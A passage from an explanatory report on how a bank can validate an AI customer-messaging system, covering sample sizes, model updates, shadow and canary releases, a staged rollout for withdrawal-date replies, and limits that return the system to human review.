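The claim covers only the kind of message in the sample. Huyut's models apparently got the same loans wrong almost every time, so a sample with few customers writing just after their deadline would have made the models look much safer than they were. A sample of 3,000 messages with no errors also doesn't rule out rare disasters. To show that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 messages, the bank would need about 300,000 messages without that error, so it has to rely mainly on limits that make such errors impossible.

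Checking 3,000 messages at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. At $45 an hour, this costs $22,500, as much as reviewing every message for a day and a half in the break-even example, at 10,000 messages a day.

### When the model changes

All 3,000 messages came from one version of the system. If the supplier updates the model, the bank has no random sample from the new version, so the old result no longer supports its claim of 1 in 1,000. The new model may be better overall but still fail where the old one succeeded. Payzun and colleagues warn that a newer model can score higher on benchmarks yet differ in when it refuses, how reliably it uses tools and how it responds to particular wordings.

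They would treat replacing any component, including the search software, the instructions and the guard model, as a controlled change that requires new tests. These would cover cases the system used to get right, its known failures and high-risk situations. Steptoe reports that under the OCC's framework too, a single validation may not be enough for such systems.

Instead of checking another 3,000 messages from scratch, the bank may be able to give the new version the same questions, with the same account data and manual, and compare its answers with the old ones. If 2,900 replies tell customers the same thing as before, specialists have to judge only the 100 that differ. This is a good way to see what the update changed, but the bank may have tuned its instructions to those questions, so it still needs a smaller sample of new questions.

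This works only if the bank knows about the update. The bank should use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one. Otherwise, the contract should require the supplier to notify the bank of changes to the model.

### Releasing one kind of message at a time

A bank can gather this evidence gradually, without exposing all its customers to an untested system. For high-impact systems, Payzun and colleagues recommend shadow mode, in which the system handles real cases but its output has no effect, and canary releases, in which it handles only a small share of cases at first. Draft-only mode already works much like shadow mode, because the log records what the model would have sent.

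Saurack writes that large brokers commonly keep AI internal and supervised at first, then extend it to clients cautiously. Morgan Stanley planned to test digital assistants in summer 2026 that would talk to wealth management clients at all hours, analyse investments and suggest strategies. An executive told Reuters that human oversight would remain constant and the assistants would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. That oversight probably doesn't mean approving every reply, since few advisers would be available overnight to do so. Investment strategy is also a risky subject to start with.

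A bank could begin with a much narrower task, such as telling loan customers the last day of their withdrawal period. Suppose 300 customers ask about this each day.

1. Employees approve every reply, while specialists check the drafts from ten days, 3,000 in all.
2. If the drafts pass, the system answers one customer in twenty directly, and employees approve the rest.
3. If nothing goes wrong for a month, the system answers everyone who asks this question. It holds any reply that mentions another subject, and specialists check a random 30 replies a day.
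4. If the results cross a limit set in advance, employees approve every reply again.

Specialists checking the daily sample can find a large fault fairly soon. If a fault makes 2 percent of replies wrong, they have a 45 percent chance of catching a wrong reply on the first day and a 95 percent chance within five days, assuming they recognise the error. By the fifth day, about 30 customers have received a wrong date, and the bank has to find and correct those replies.

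The number of errors that sends the system back to review should depend on how serious they are. The bank could set the limit at two minor errors in the last 1,000 checked replies, or one error that could make a customer lose a legal right, such as a wrong withdrawal date. If any error triggered a return, a system that was wrong once in 1,000 messages would go back to review about once a month. A change to the model, the instructions or the withdrawal rules should also send the system back to review until the new tests are complete.

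Someone other than the manager whose budget benefits should set the limit and decide when to move to the next step. The bank also has to remain able to return to human review. Reviewing 300 replies a day at two minutes each takes ten hours, and if the bank has already dismissed the people who could do this, it will have to choose between making customers wait and leaving a faulty system running.
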